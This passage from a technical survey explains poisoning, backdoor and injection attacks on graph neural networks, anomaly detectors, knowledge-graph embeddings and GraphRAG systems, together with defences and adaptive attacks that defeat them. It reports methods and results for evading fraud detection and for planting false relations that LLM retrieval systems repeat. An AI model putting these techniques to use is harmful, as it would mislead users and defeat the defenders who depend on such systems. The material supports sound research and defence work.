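3. Calculate the meta-gradient $g_{uv}$ for every pair of nodes. The score of a change is $g_{uv}$ if the edge is missing and $-g_{uv}$ if it exists.
4. Make the permitted change with the highest score.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

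The surrogate is the linear model that Nettack uses, except that it keeps the softmax. The attacker needs the graph, the attributes and the training labels, but not the defender's model.

To calculate an exact meta-gradient, the attacker has to store the weights from all 100 steps and compute second derivatives. An approximation avoids both by adding up the ordinary gradients from each step, as if the weights at that step didn't depend on the graph. Every version still stores a value for each pair of nodes, which limited the attack to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

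### What the 2019 attack achieved

The table gives the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after each attack changed 5% of the edges. The random attack, DICE, deletes edges between nodes with the same label and adds edges between nodes with different labels. Unlike the other attacks, it uses all the true labels.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
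| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| One ordinary gradient after training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Summed gradients, labelled nodes | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| Summed gradients, labelled nodes and guesses | 20.7% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Meta-gradient, labelled nodes | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-gradient, guessed labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

On Citeseer, the strongest attack made the GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignores edges. The attack in the row for one ordinary gradient was almost useless because it ignored its effect on training.

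Replacing the attacker's guesses with the true labels made little difference on Citeseer and the blogs, and it weakened the attack on Cora-ML. Keeping the remaining labels secret would therefore offer little protection. Hiding the graph might help more. An attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes and had a 10% budget raised the error rate to 21.2% on Cora-ML. The increase was smaller on Citeseer, where the error rate reached 28.7%.

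These are historical results for small graphs and models with no defence. The budget was also large, at 5% of the edges, or about 400 changes in Cora-ML. With a 1% budget, the error rate on Cora-ML rose only from 16.6% to 17.0%, though on the blogs it rose from 6.4% to 11.4%. Later work has applied the same idea to other tasks. For example, *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) attacks models that predict missing edges.

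### Better guesses in the 2026 successor

Peng and Xu identify two weaknesses in how the 2019 attack uses predicted labels. The attack gives each unlabelled node one definite label, even when the surrogate's prediction is uncertain, so it can amplify the surrogate's mistakes. It also predicts the labels only once, on the clean graph, so they fit the graph less well as the attack changes it.

The MetaDist attack uses two surrogate models. A "teacher", trained first on the clean graph, gives each unlabelled node a probability $p_c$ for every label $c$. A "student", trained on the altered graph, gives probabilities $q_c$. The attack looks for edge changes that maximise the average reverse KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, $\sum_c q_c\log(q_c/p_c)$.

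Reverse KL concentrates the attack on nodes the student is unsure about. Suppose there are two labels and the teacher is 95% confident that an account is honest. The strength of the attack's gradient at that account depends on the student's confidence:

| Student's probability of "honest" | Cross-entropy | Ordinary KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
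| 1% | 1.98 | 1.88 | 0.15 |

Cross-entropy and ordinary KL put the most weight on the account in the last row, which the student already gets wrong. The 2019 attack used cross-entropy, so it wasted part of its budget, just as evasion attacks with this loss do.

The teacher takes one small step after each edge change, using the student's latest training gradient, to keep the guesses current. Fully retraining the teacher would make it identical to the student and leave nothing to maximise.

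The table compares the accuracy of a GCN after different attacks changed 5% of the edges:

| Graph | No attack | 2019 attack with guessed labels | Best other earlier attack | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Citeseer | 72.1% | 68.3% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| Political blogs | 95.2% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Cora-ML | 85.6% | 80.6% | 75.4% | 73.8% |

MetaDist improved on the best earlier attack by 1.6 to 6 points, but its advantage on Cora-ML disappeared against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour (76.8% against 76.9%). Most of the gain came from the loss function. Replacing it with ordinary KL divergence gave an accuracy of 75.0% on Cora. Leaving out the teacher's updates gave 68.4%, which differs from the full attack's result by no more than the normal variation between runs.

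Peng and Xu also tested three defended models, which kept between 71.8% and 78.7% accuracy on Cora. On the blogs, Pro-GNN, which learns a corrected graph along with the model, kept 85.6%, but the other two did no better than an undefended GCN. MetaDist chose its edges using ordinary GCNs, so an attacker who knew the defence might do more damage.

### Altering the answers while the defender collects the graph

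A defender may never see the true graph. Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the answers the defender uses to build the graph, so the OddBall detector fits its line to false data. Someone who plants false facts in a knowledge graph's sources could similarly corrupt that graph as it is built.

If a node and its neighbours have $E$ edges among them and the line predicts $\hat E$, OddBall's anomaly score is

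$$\frac{\max(E,\hat E)}{\min(E,\hat E)}\,\ln\big(|E-\hat E|+1\big).$$

Suppose an account has 20 contacts who have no edges to each other, and the line predicts 60 edges. The score is $3\ln 41$, or about 11.1. If the attacker falsely reports 20 edges among the contacts and the line does not move, the score falls to $1.5\ln 21$, or about 4.6.

Changing the graph moves the line that OddBall fits, so this is also a two-level problem. It is easier than poisoning a neural network because OddBall uses least squares, which has an exact formula that the attacker can substitute into the objective. BinarizedAttack then searches with two variables for each pair of nodes, one binary and one continuous. It calculates the scores with the binary variable, so the scores reflect complete edge changes, and uses the gradient to adjust the continuous variable, which determines the binary one.

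Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on two synthetic graphs and on samples of about 1,000 nodes from three real networks. The attack lowered the targets' total anomaly score by up to 90%. With 30 targets, it changed fewer than 5% of the edges, and on the real networks it needed about four to nine changes per target.

The same changes affected detectors the attacker had not studied. With ReFeX, which builds its features from the graph recursively, the targets' anomaly probabilities fell by 56% after 100 changes to a network of Wikipedia votes. With GAL, a GNN-based detector, they fell by about 25% when 2% of the edges changed.

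Fitting the line with Huber regression or RANSAC, which discount outliers, helped only slightly. These methods protect the line, but they can't restore the targets' own edge counts, which the attacker has also falsified.

Privacy protections don't rule out poisoning, because users who add noise to their own data can also lie about it. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) describes such attacks on statistics about changing graphs as largely unexplored.

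### Changing the training labels

An attacker who can't change any edges may still be able to change labels. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, point out that labels usually come from an automated process or from crowds of users, and that a malicious user may be able to influence either. A bank that labels accounts from customers' complaints, for example, has this weakness.

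Edges make a false label more damaging. Suppose only three accounts in a connected group of 200 have known labels, and all three are labelled "honest". If an attacker changes two of those labels to "fraud", a model that relies on edges may label much of the group as fraudulent. According to *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), which develops certificates against this attack, a single well-chosen flip lowered a GCN's accuracy by over 17% on a small version of Cora-ML.

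Earlier measurements of label poisoning attacks are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found five common flaws in how researchers tested them. In some settings, the leading attacks were no better than flipping labels at random. Correcting the flaws changed the results on Cora-ML by up to 19.37%. Lingam and colleagues (2024) reported an average discrepancy of about 9% and introduced attacks up to about 8% stronger than the previous best.

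*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) proposes a defence that uses edges to find suspicious labels. A separate network learns similar representations for neighbours with the same label and different ones for neighbours with different labels. Labelled nodes that fit badly with their neighbours get high scores. The defence gives each of the highest-scoring nodes the wrong-looking label that most increases the classifier's loss, trains on the result and repeats.

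When there are only two labels, flipping a poisoned label restores the correct one, but this procedure also corrupts the label of a correctly labelled node that has unusual neighbours. Bissessur and colleagues report that the defence outperforms earlier ones at several poisoning rates. It relies on neighbours usually sharing a label, so it would work poorly on a network of fraudsters and accomplices.

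### Backdoors that a small subgraph triggers

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until the attacker supplies a pattern called a trigger. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) describes the usual backdoor attack on a graph. The attacker attaches a small subgraph, the trigger, to some training nodes and changes their labels to a chosen target label, so the model learns to associate the subgraph with that label. Later, the attacker attaches a similar subgraph to any node they want the model to give the target label. The GNN's averaging carries the trigger's attributes across the new edge, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the node's own attributes.

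The attack is harder when the attacker can't change labels. A fraudster could open a few accounts, send payments from them to customers the bank has already marked as honest, and later connect similar accounts to a fraudulent one. But the model can recognise the honest customers from their other neighbours, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, measured this difficulty. On PubMed, the best of four existing methods succeeded on 71.1% of targets with 100 poisoned training nodes and on 71.5% with 300. Adding triggers hardly helped because the model's predictions still depended little on them.

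Their own attack, Ba-Logic, makes the trigger harder for the model to ignore. It poisons training nodes that have the target label but look atypical, since these give the model less other evidence for that label. A small neural network then generates a trigger for each node. It learns to make the surrogate model's prediction depend more on the trigger than on the node's real neighbours, while keeping the trigger's attributes similar to the node's own.

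The table shows how often triggered nodes received the target label from a GCN, along with the model's accuracy on nodes without triggers:

| Graph | UGBA without label changes | Ba-Logic | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy after Ba-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 68.3% | 98.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| PubMed | 71.2% | 96.8% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Flickr | 66.5% | 99.98% | 46.2% | 46.1% |
| arXiv | 69.7% | 98.0% | 66.6% | 65.8% |

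UGBA, one of the strongest earlier attacks, normally changes labels as well.

Existing defences barely affected Ba-Logic on arXiv. Its success rate was 96.8% against GCN-Prune, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes and so would be expected to miss triggers that closely resemble their hosts. It was 93.2% against RIGBD, which had reduced UGBA's success rate to 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues also designed four defences against their own attack, mostly by penalising predictions that depend too much on a few nodes. The best still let 80.1% of attacks succeed.

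Backdoors also work on graph foundation models, which learn from many graphs before users adapt them to a task. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) varied the trigger from one to 15 nodes and the poisoning rate from 10% to 100%. Larger triggers and higher rates both increased success, which was already high at 10%. But 10% is a large share for an outsider to control, and the experiment didn't test lower rates.

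### Signs of poisoning

Unusual edges are the most obvious sign of poisoning, though they are hard to identify. In the 2019 meta-gradient attack on Cora-ML, 71% of the changes added an edge between nodes with different labels, and another 15% deleted one between nodes with the same label. But a defender doesn't know most of the labels, and clean graphs also contain edges between nodes with different labels. The false edges tended slightly to join nodes that had few edges and had been far apart, but none of the three structural measures Zügner and Günnemann examined clearly separated them from the original edges. Wang and colleagues note that changing a few nodes can affect distant ones, so inspecting the edges around a wrong prediction may also miss the cause.

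Shifts in the graph's statistics can reveal a larger attack. Zhu and colleagues compared OddBall's node and edge counts before and after their strongest attacks. The node counts did not change significantly. At a strict 1% significance level, they found a change in the edge counts in only one of 15 experiments and concluded that the attack was hard to notice. At the more common 5% level, the same test would have flagged ten of the 15. However, like the degree-distribution test, this test needs a clean graph for comparison.

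A node's label may be false if it differs from its neighbours' labels. Bissessur and colleagues report that known label attacks don't change the overall count of such disagreements much, so the count is a weak sign of an attack. Scoring each labelled node separately is more informative, but it also flags correctly labelled nodes with unusual neighbours. Neither check finds a false label in a backdoor attack like Ba-Logic, because all the labels are true.

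Accuracy on nodes with trusted labels should fall after an attack on the whole graph, but it stays almost the same after a backdoor attack. The effect of attacks on chosen targets is between these two. Zhu and colleagues' targeted attack lowered ReFeX's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random anomaly above a random normal node, from 0.84 to 0.66 on the Wikipedia graph, although they say the attack has little effect on overall performance. A defender with reliable labels could have noticed this drop.

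RIGBD looks for triggers by deleting random edges and checking whether the model's predictions change. Ba-Logic evaded this check, and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) notes that the check is less reliable when the attacker hides the trigger in a node's attributes instead of in attached nodes.

A defender with an older copy of the graph can train one model on each version and test both on the same graph, as Zügner and Günnemann did. A large difference in their results would suggest that something in the newer data changed the weights. The comparison can't detect false edges already in the older copy, and genuine changes to the graph could also produce a difference.

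## Adding fake nodes and false facts

An attacker who can't change any existing edge, attribute or label can often still add new data. Anyone can register an account, review a product or upload a document without access to other people's records. Node injection adds new nodes and connects them to existing ones. Because it doesn't require such access, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra consider it more realistic than altering a graph's existing contents (*GRAPHTEXTACK*, 2025). In the six-account graph, two new accounts were enough to change T's label. Injection is easiest where one side can create an edge alone, as with a citation or a payment.

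### Choosing attributes and edges together

Let $X$ hold the attributes of the existing nodes and $A$ their edges. Node injection produces a larger graph:

$$X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\X_{\text{new}}\end{bmatrix},\qquad A'=\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\B^{\top}&O\end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker chooses the new nodes' attributes $X_{\text{new}}$, their edges $B$ to existing nodes and any edges $O$ among the new nodes, but can't change $X$ or $A$. The budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of edges each can have. The new attributes must usually stay between the smallest and largest values already in the graph.

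The best edges for a fake node depend on its attributes, and vice versa. For example, a fake account that looks honest can hide a fraudulent account if the attacker connects the two, but connecting it to an account the model already classifies as honest has little effect. Many attacks nevertheless set the edges first and then adjust the attributes by gradient descent.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, prove that injection can do at least as much damage as modification to a linearised GNN with no defence. Where a modification attack would add an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the attacker can instead create a node $w$, connect it to both, and give it attributes that have the same effect on the prediction for $u$. Adjusting those attributes further can increase the damage. However, the proof counts a new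 node as one change, even though it comes with two edges and a full set of attributes, so an injection attack can alter more of the graph on the same budget.

### Why fake nodes stand out

The attributes that do the most damage also make a fake node unlike its neighbours. Chen and colleagues measure a node's homophily by the cosine similarity between its attributes and the weighted sum of its neighbours' attributes:

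$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_u}}\Big).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of attributes point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. In one analysis, a fake node's similarity to the target never rises as gradient descent adjusts the fake node. A defence can therefore cut edges between dissimilar nodes.

For example, suppose a model sums each of two attributes, evidence of fraud and evidence of honesty, over an account and its neighbours, and chooses the label with the larger total. The target and its two neighbours each have the values (2, 0), so the totals are 6 for "fraud" and 0 for "honest". No attribute can exceed 10.

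| Edges the defence cuts | Fake nodes that change the label | Totals | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One with (0, 7) | 6 and 7 | 0 |
| Similarity of 0.1 or less | One with (1, 8) | 7 and 8 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of 0.5 or less | Two with (5, 8.5) | 16 and 17 | 0.51 |

The weak threshold barely hinders the attacker. The strict one stops the attacker from succeeding with a single node, but it would also remove more genuine edges.

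Chen and colleagues prove that a defence of this kind can make injection no more harmful than modification, but the proof assumes that each node's attributes completely reveal its label. A classifier wouldn't need the edges in such a graph, so the result applies to an unusually easy case for the defender.

They then show how an attacker can adapt. Their attack adds the average homophily of the fake nodes to its objective, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and so looks for nodes that do damage while still resembling their neighbours. The table shows what this did for TDGIA, an injection attack from 2021. The three middle columns give the accuracy of whichever similarity-based defence did best:

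| Graph | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with the homophily term | Neural network without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Amazon computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| arXiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

The original attack did little damage to the defended models on Cora and Citeseer, only because it was not designed to avoid the defence. Adding the homophily term made the attack strong enough to leave those models less accurate than a network that ignores edges. The attacker chose the changes using a GCN surrogate, without access to the defended models.

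The homophily term mainly helps the attack against defences that rely on similarity. Across all the models tested on Cora, it lowered average accuracy under TDGIA only from 66.9% to 65.2%, and a large $\lambda$ slightly weakened the attack on an undefended GCN. Models that also used layer normalisation and adversarial training did much better, with the best keeping 79.5% accuracy on Cora and 63.6% on arXiv.

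Fake nodes don't always reduce homophily. In the fake-news attack by Foth and colleagues, the attacker could attach only real users, with their attributes unchanged. Homophily hardly changed, and no attacked graph had lower homophily than the lowest in the training graphs. A check for unusually low homophily would not have detected the attack. A fraudster who copies genuine profiles might escape detection for the same reason.

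### When the attributes must come from real text

The attacks above assume that the attacker can set a node's attributes to any permitted numbers. In a citation graph, the attacker can only upload a paper, which the defender's software then converts into numbers. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this restriction weakens injection.

Their first method calculates the most damaging numbers and then uses a model trained to reverse the conversion to recover a matching text. Their second asks a language model for text that should mislead a classifier, such as a paper that seems to belong to several fields. The table gives a GCN's accuracy after each attack:

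| Graph | No attack | Numbers chosen freely | Text recovered from the numbers | Text written to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 31.1% | 65.8% | 80.8% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 21.5% | 65.1% | 73.3% |
| PubMed | 87.9% | 38.3% | 58.6% | 77.5% |

The column for freely chosen numbers shows results for the strongest of five attacks. Both text columns show results for the same one of the five, which chooses its edges with meta-gradients.

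Text recovery fails because most lists of numbers don't correspond to any sensible text. On Cora, the recovered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to the numbers the attacker wanted. Adding Chen and colleagues' homophily term raised this to 0.67 by keeping the fake nodes closer to real ones, but the texts were still incoherent. The prompted texts were readable but did little damage.

The third method works with words directly. It assumes that the defender records which of 500 common words appear in each text, chooses the most damaging set of words, and has a language model write a text that contains them. If the target contains $k$ of these words, the fake text contains $m$, and the defence cuts edges with a similarity of $c$ or less, then roughly

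$$m-c\sqrt{mk}$$

of the fake text's words can point to other labels. With 20 words in each text and a threshold of 0.12, three shared words get the fake text past the defence, which leaves 17 to mislead the model.

The language model left out more of the required words as the list grew. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack worked best when each text had to contain about 10% of the vocabulary. Above that share, the extra words should have done more damage, but the model included too few of them.

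The word-based attack's success also depends on how the defender processes text. In one version on Cora, it lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 48.3% when the defender, as the attacker expected, recorded individual words. A defender who used a neural text encoder still had 78.2% accuracy.

A defender can also ask a language model to label each paper from its text alone, which removes the fake neighbours' influence. This gave 89.8% accuracy on PubMed. On Cora it gave only 67.9%, while a language model that saw the neighbours' text was still 74.8% accurate under attack.

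These results show that attacks on numerical attributes greatly overstate the risk from an attacker who has to submit text. But the results may understate what such an attacker can do today, because the texts were written by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and newer models follow long lists of requirements better.

### Later injection attacks

Newer methods are designed for text from the start. In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) have a language model write several candidate texts that stay on the graph's general topic but differ from the target. They then choose the candidate least similar to the target and its neighbours, giving more weight to the neighbours that most affect the prediction. They also found that earlier attacks succeeded much less often when the surrogate and the real model were trained on different data. Success rates measured with a surrogate trained on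 the defender's data therefore probably overstate what an outsider could achieve.

Ma and colleagues attack GNNs that take their attributes from a language model, using a genetic search to evolve text and edges together. The search works much like EvA's, but favours fake nodes that disturb the model's predictions and have a high PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. The number of edges at each fake node follows the graph's degree distribution, which makes the nodes harder to spot. Attacks on text alone usually lowered these models' accuracy by less than 5%, while the combined attack outperformed 12 others across five datasets.

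All these attacks are called "black-box", but they require different kinds of access. Lyu and colleagues' attacker knows some labels that the defender didn't use in training. Ma and colleagues' attacker must query the model repeatedly, which a bank could prevent or limit. *PEANUT* (2026) needs no surrogate but does need the model's representation of each node, which few companies would publish. The attacker in *S-GAP* (2026), which studies language models that take graphs as input, can't query the model but sees the whole clean graph and the training labels. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* trains its attack by reinforcement learning because attacks built on surrogates may transfer poorly.

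### How a model scores a fact

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Karl, owns, Account 42). Each triple is an edge with a named type. Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers train embedding models to predict the missing triples.

An embedding model gives every entity and relation a list of numbers, then combines three such lists into a score. DistMult multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, while TransE treats the relation as a step from the subject to the object:

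$$\text{DistMult: }\ \sum_i s_i\,r_i\,o_i\qquad\qquad \text{TransE: }\ -\lVert s+r-o\rVert.$$

Training adjusts the numbers so that known triples score higher than false ones. To predict who Karl is affiliated with, the model scores (Karl, affiliated with, $o$) for every entity $o$ and ranks the results.

These models can also learn logical patterns, similar to the formulas in a Markov logic network:

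| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If $x$ has a relation to $y$, then $y$ has the same relation to $x$ |
| Inversion | If Karl owns an account, then the account is owned by Karl |
| Composition | If $x$ has one relation to $z$, and $z$ has another to $y$, then $x$ has a third relation to $y$ |

The patterns help a model fill gaps, but they also let an attacker promote a false triple without adding it directly.

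### Lowering the rank of a true fact

Suppose a fraud investigator's model ranks Joe, a known criminal, as Karl's most likely affiliate. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that lowers the rank of such a fact by raising the rank of a decoy, such as (Karl, affiliated with, Bob). The attacker can't add the decoy directly, because the ranking excludes triples already in the graph. Under the symmetry pattern, the attacker instead adds the decoy in reverse, (Bob, affiliated with, Karl).

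In DistMult, swapping the subject and object doesn't change the score, so training on the added triple raises its score and the decoy's score by the same amount. For example, if Karl is (1, 2), the relation is (1, 1), Joe is (2, 1) and Bob is (1, 0.5), then Joe scores 4 and Bob scores 2. The gradient of the added triple's score with respect to Bob's numbers is (1, 2), so a training step of size 0.5 moves Bob to (1.5, 1.5). If nothing else moves, Bob now scores 4.5 and Joe drops to second place.

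Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the attack on WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, and FB15k-237, a graph of general facts. The targets were missing true triples that the clean model ranked in the top ten. After adding the attacker's triples, the researchers retrained each model and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which counts first place as 1, second as 0.5, third as 0.33 and so on:

| Model | WN18RR, no attack | WN18RR, random additions near the targets | WN18RR, symmetry | FB15k-237, no attack | FB15k-237, symmetry |
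|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

On WN18RR, the symmetry attack reduced the share of targets that DistMult ranked first from 85% to 32%. It was less effective on FB15k-237, probably because entities there have more edges and each prediction draws on more facts. An earlier poisoning attack did about as well against ComplEx on FB15k-237 and TransE on WN18RR.

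The other patterns were usually less effective. Inversion attacks had few inverse relations to exploit because the creators of both datasets had removed them. On an older version of WN18RR that still contained them, inversion was the strongest attack on ComplEx. Composition backfired against TransE on WN18RR, raising the targets' mean reciprocal rank from 0.36 to 0.53. The model seems to have learned a pattern from the added facts that improved its predictions generally, including those for the targets.

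The attacker had full knowledge of the model and attacked all the targets at once. For DistMult on WN18RR, the attacker could add up to two triples for each of 1,315 targets, for a total of up to 2,630, or about 3% of the training data. The four models date from 2013 to 2018, so the results are stronger evidence about how learned patterns can mislead a model than about how often the attack would succeed against a current model.

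### False relations in automatically built graphs

Many language-model systems look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). GraphRAG uses a language model to extract entities and relations from the documents and joins them into a knowledge graph. It then groups closely connected entities into communities and writes a summary of each. When a user asks a question, it retrieves the relevant parts of the graph and some of the original text.

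This process can filter out an isolated falsehood. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds text with a wrong answer to a particular question. The attack succeeded on 88.4% of general-knowledge questions with ordinary retrieval but only 57.6% with GraphRAG.

Liang and colleagues give two reasons. While building the graph, the language model may omit the false statement, or correct it if the same passage contains the truth. GraphRAG also gives priority to relations between entities with many edges, and a newly invented entity has few. A GCN's normalisation does the opposite, giving more weight to neighbours with few edges.

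Their own attack, GragPoison, takes advantage of relations that several questions share. One user may ask how to detect a piece of malware and another how to limit its damage, and both answers depend on which technique the malware uses. A single false relation that names another technique can spoil both answers. The attack works in three stages:

1. A language model infers which relations the target questions depend on, since the attacker can't see the graph. The attack chooses those that cover the most questions.
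2. It adds text that replaces each chosen relation with a false one and presents the difference as a recent change.
3. It adds further relations around the false entity, which give it more edges and a place in the community summaries.

Each false relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average when GPT-4o wrote the text. The table compares success rates, counting any wrong answer as a success:

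| Questions | PoisonedRAG, ordinary retrieval | PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | GragPoison, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Some of these questions might have received wrong answers without an attack. But when Liang and colleagues required the attacker's chosen answer, GragPoison still succeeded on 73.8% to 95.0% of questions. It also used 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. (The paper's introduction claims 68% less, which these results don't support.)

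The third stage was essential, since adding three supporting relations instead of none raised the success rate by 40% to 60%. A larger collection of documents offered little protection, as quadrupling its size lowered the rate only from 92.5% to 89.2%.

The attacker has to know roughly what users will ask, and saves effort only if the questions share relations. GPT-4o-mini built and queried the graph in these tests, so a system with a newer model might filter out more or fewer false facts.

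Other attacks also focus on how false text enters the graph. *KEPo* (2026) finds that ordinary poisoned text forms isolated pieces of the graph that rank low in retrieval. Its attack instead adds an invented history in which an accepted fact gradually gives way to the false one, which connects the falsehood to existing knowledge. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) alters existing documents, so it suits an attacker with editing rights, as on a public wiki. One version produced the attacker's chosen wrong answers in over 93% of cases. Another changed less than 0.05% of the text, which broke up the graph and lowered answer accuracy from 95% to 50%.

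Liang and colleagues found that simple defences hardly affected GragPoison. Rephrasing the questions lowered its success rate by at most 2.9 points, because the rephrased questions still depended on the same relations. Letting the language model use its own knowledge lowered the rate by at most 5.8 points. A test for unnatural text was little better than guessing when GPT-4o had written the false passages.

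Labelling each passage with the trustworthiness of its source worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate on general-knowledge questions from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers scored questionable sources three out of five and clean ones five, so the labels already showed which passages to doubt. A real defender would have to work out which sources to trust, and an attacker could try to publish through a trusted one.

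## Building a defence and testing it against an informed attacker

Defences for graph neural networks (GNNs) may clean the graph before the model uses it, change how the model combines a node's neighbours, or change how the model trains. Many work well against attacks designed for an undefended model but fail against an attacker who knows the defence. For example, Chen and colleagues' injection attack evaded similarity-based defences once its objective favoured fake nodes that resembled their neighbours. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is one designed against the particular defence.

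### Removing suspicious edges

Attacks on GNNs tend to connect dissimilar nodes, so a simple defence removes edges whose endpoints have little in common. Jaccard-GCN does this once, before training. For each edge, it divides the number of attributes that both endpoints have by the number that at least one has, and deletes the edge if the result is below a threshold. If two papers each contain 20 of the recorded words and share two, the result is 2/38, or about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove the edge between them.

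GNNGuard repeats the comparison before every layer, using the cosine similarity of the nodes' current representations. It removes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives more weight to edges between similar nodes.

Both methods take little compute. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, GNNGuard trained in about four seconds on PubMed. The greater drawback is that they remove genuine edges in graphs where neighbours are normally dissimilar. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages that often link to pages with other labels, GNNGuard deleted every edge. Changing edges can't affect a model that removes them all, so the benchmark recorded no successful attacks at any budget, a result that could be mistaken for a perfect defence.

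An attacker can get past a filter by adding only edges that the filter will keep. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* adapts Nettack to Jaccard-GCN in this way. The first working attack took about half an hour to develop. A filter also can't restore genuine edges that an attacker has deleted, and the paper reports that deletions were especially useful against GNNGuard.

When nodes have text, a defender could use a language model to judge whether each edge is plausible. The model might catch a false citation between two papers that share common words but have unrelated subjects. Checking every edge would take a lot of computation on a large graph, since the arXiv citation graph has about 1.2 million edges. An adaptive test would give the attacker a similar language model and let them add any false edge that this model accepts. The test should also let the attacker rewrite the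 text at nodes they control, because language models that classify nodes lost about a fifth of their accuracy under the text attack in *ZeroGAR*.

### Keeping only the main patterns in the graph

SVD-GCN looks for suspicious structure and ignores attributes. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix of edges into simple patterns, ordered by importance. The defence keeps only the most important patterns, because Nettack's changes mostly affect the less important ones. The resulting matrix is dense, with a value for almost every pair of nodes, so the method suits only small graphs.

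An ordinary attack wastes much of its budget on edges that the approximation removes. Gradient attacks also struggle, because small changes to the graph make the gradient of the decomposition unstable. The researchers got around both problems by estimating how much of each change would survive. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the patterns the defence keeps. Its diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ measures how well a change at node $i$ survives, and the estimate for a pair of nodes is the average

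$$W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}).$$

For example, if a well-connected node scores 0.9 and an ordinary one 0.1, an edge between them keeps about half its strength. An edge between two ordinary nodes keeps a tenth. The attack replaces the decomposition with the original approximation plus each change multiplied by its $W_{ij}$, which gives useful gradients.

This attack took about three days to develop and broke the defence. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The strongest attacks connected nodes to very high-degree nodes, as the estimates would suggest. SVD-GCN's designers had tested it against their own adaptive attack, but that attack did much less damage, even though it could make small changes to every pair of nodes, so the test made the defence look more robust than it was.

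ProGNN learns a corrected graph and the model's weights together. Its training objective favours a graph that stays close to the original, has few edges, connects similar nodes and can be described by a few main patterns. Training therefore takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expected their experiments with ProGNN to need several days on a GPU.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

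A defence can also leave the edges alone and change how the model combines neighbours. Suppose a node has three genuine neighbours with a value of 1, and an attacker adds one with a value of −10. The average becomes −1.75, but the median stays at 1. The median stops protecting the node once the attacker adds enough false neighbours:

| False neighbours | Average of all neighbours | Median of all neighbours |
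|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.4 | 1 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | −5.3 | −10 |

With three false neighbours, the two middle values are 1 and −10, so the median is halfway between them. With four, the false neighbours are the majority and determine the result. A median limits the effect of extreme values, but it doesn't protect a node when too many of its neighbours are false. A node with only one genuine neighbour is especially vulnerable, since a single false neighbour makes up half the total.

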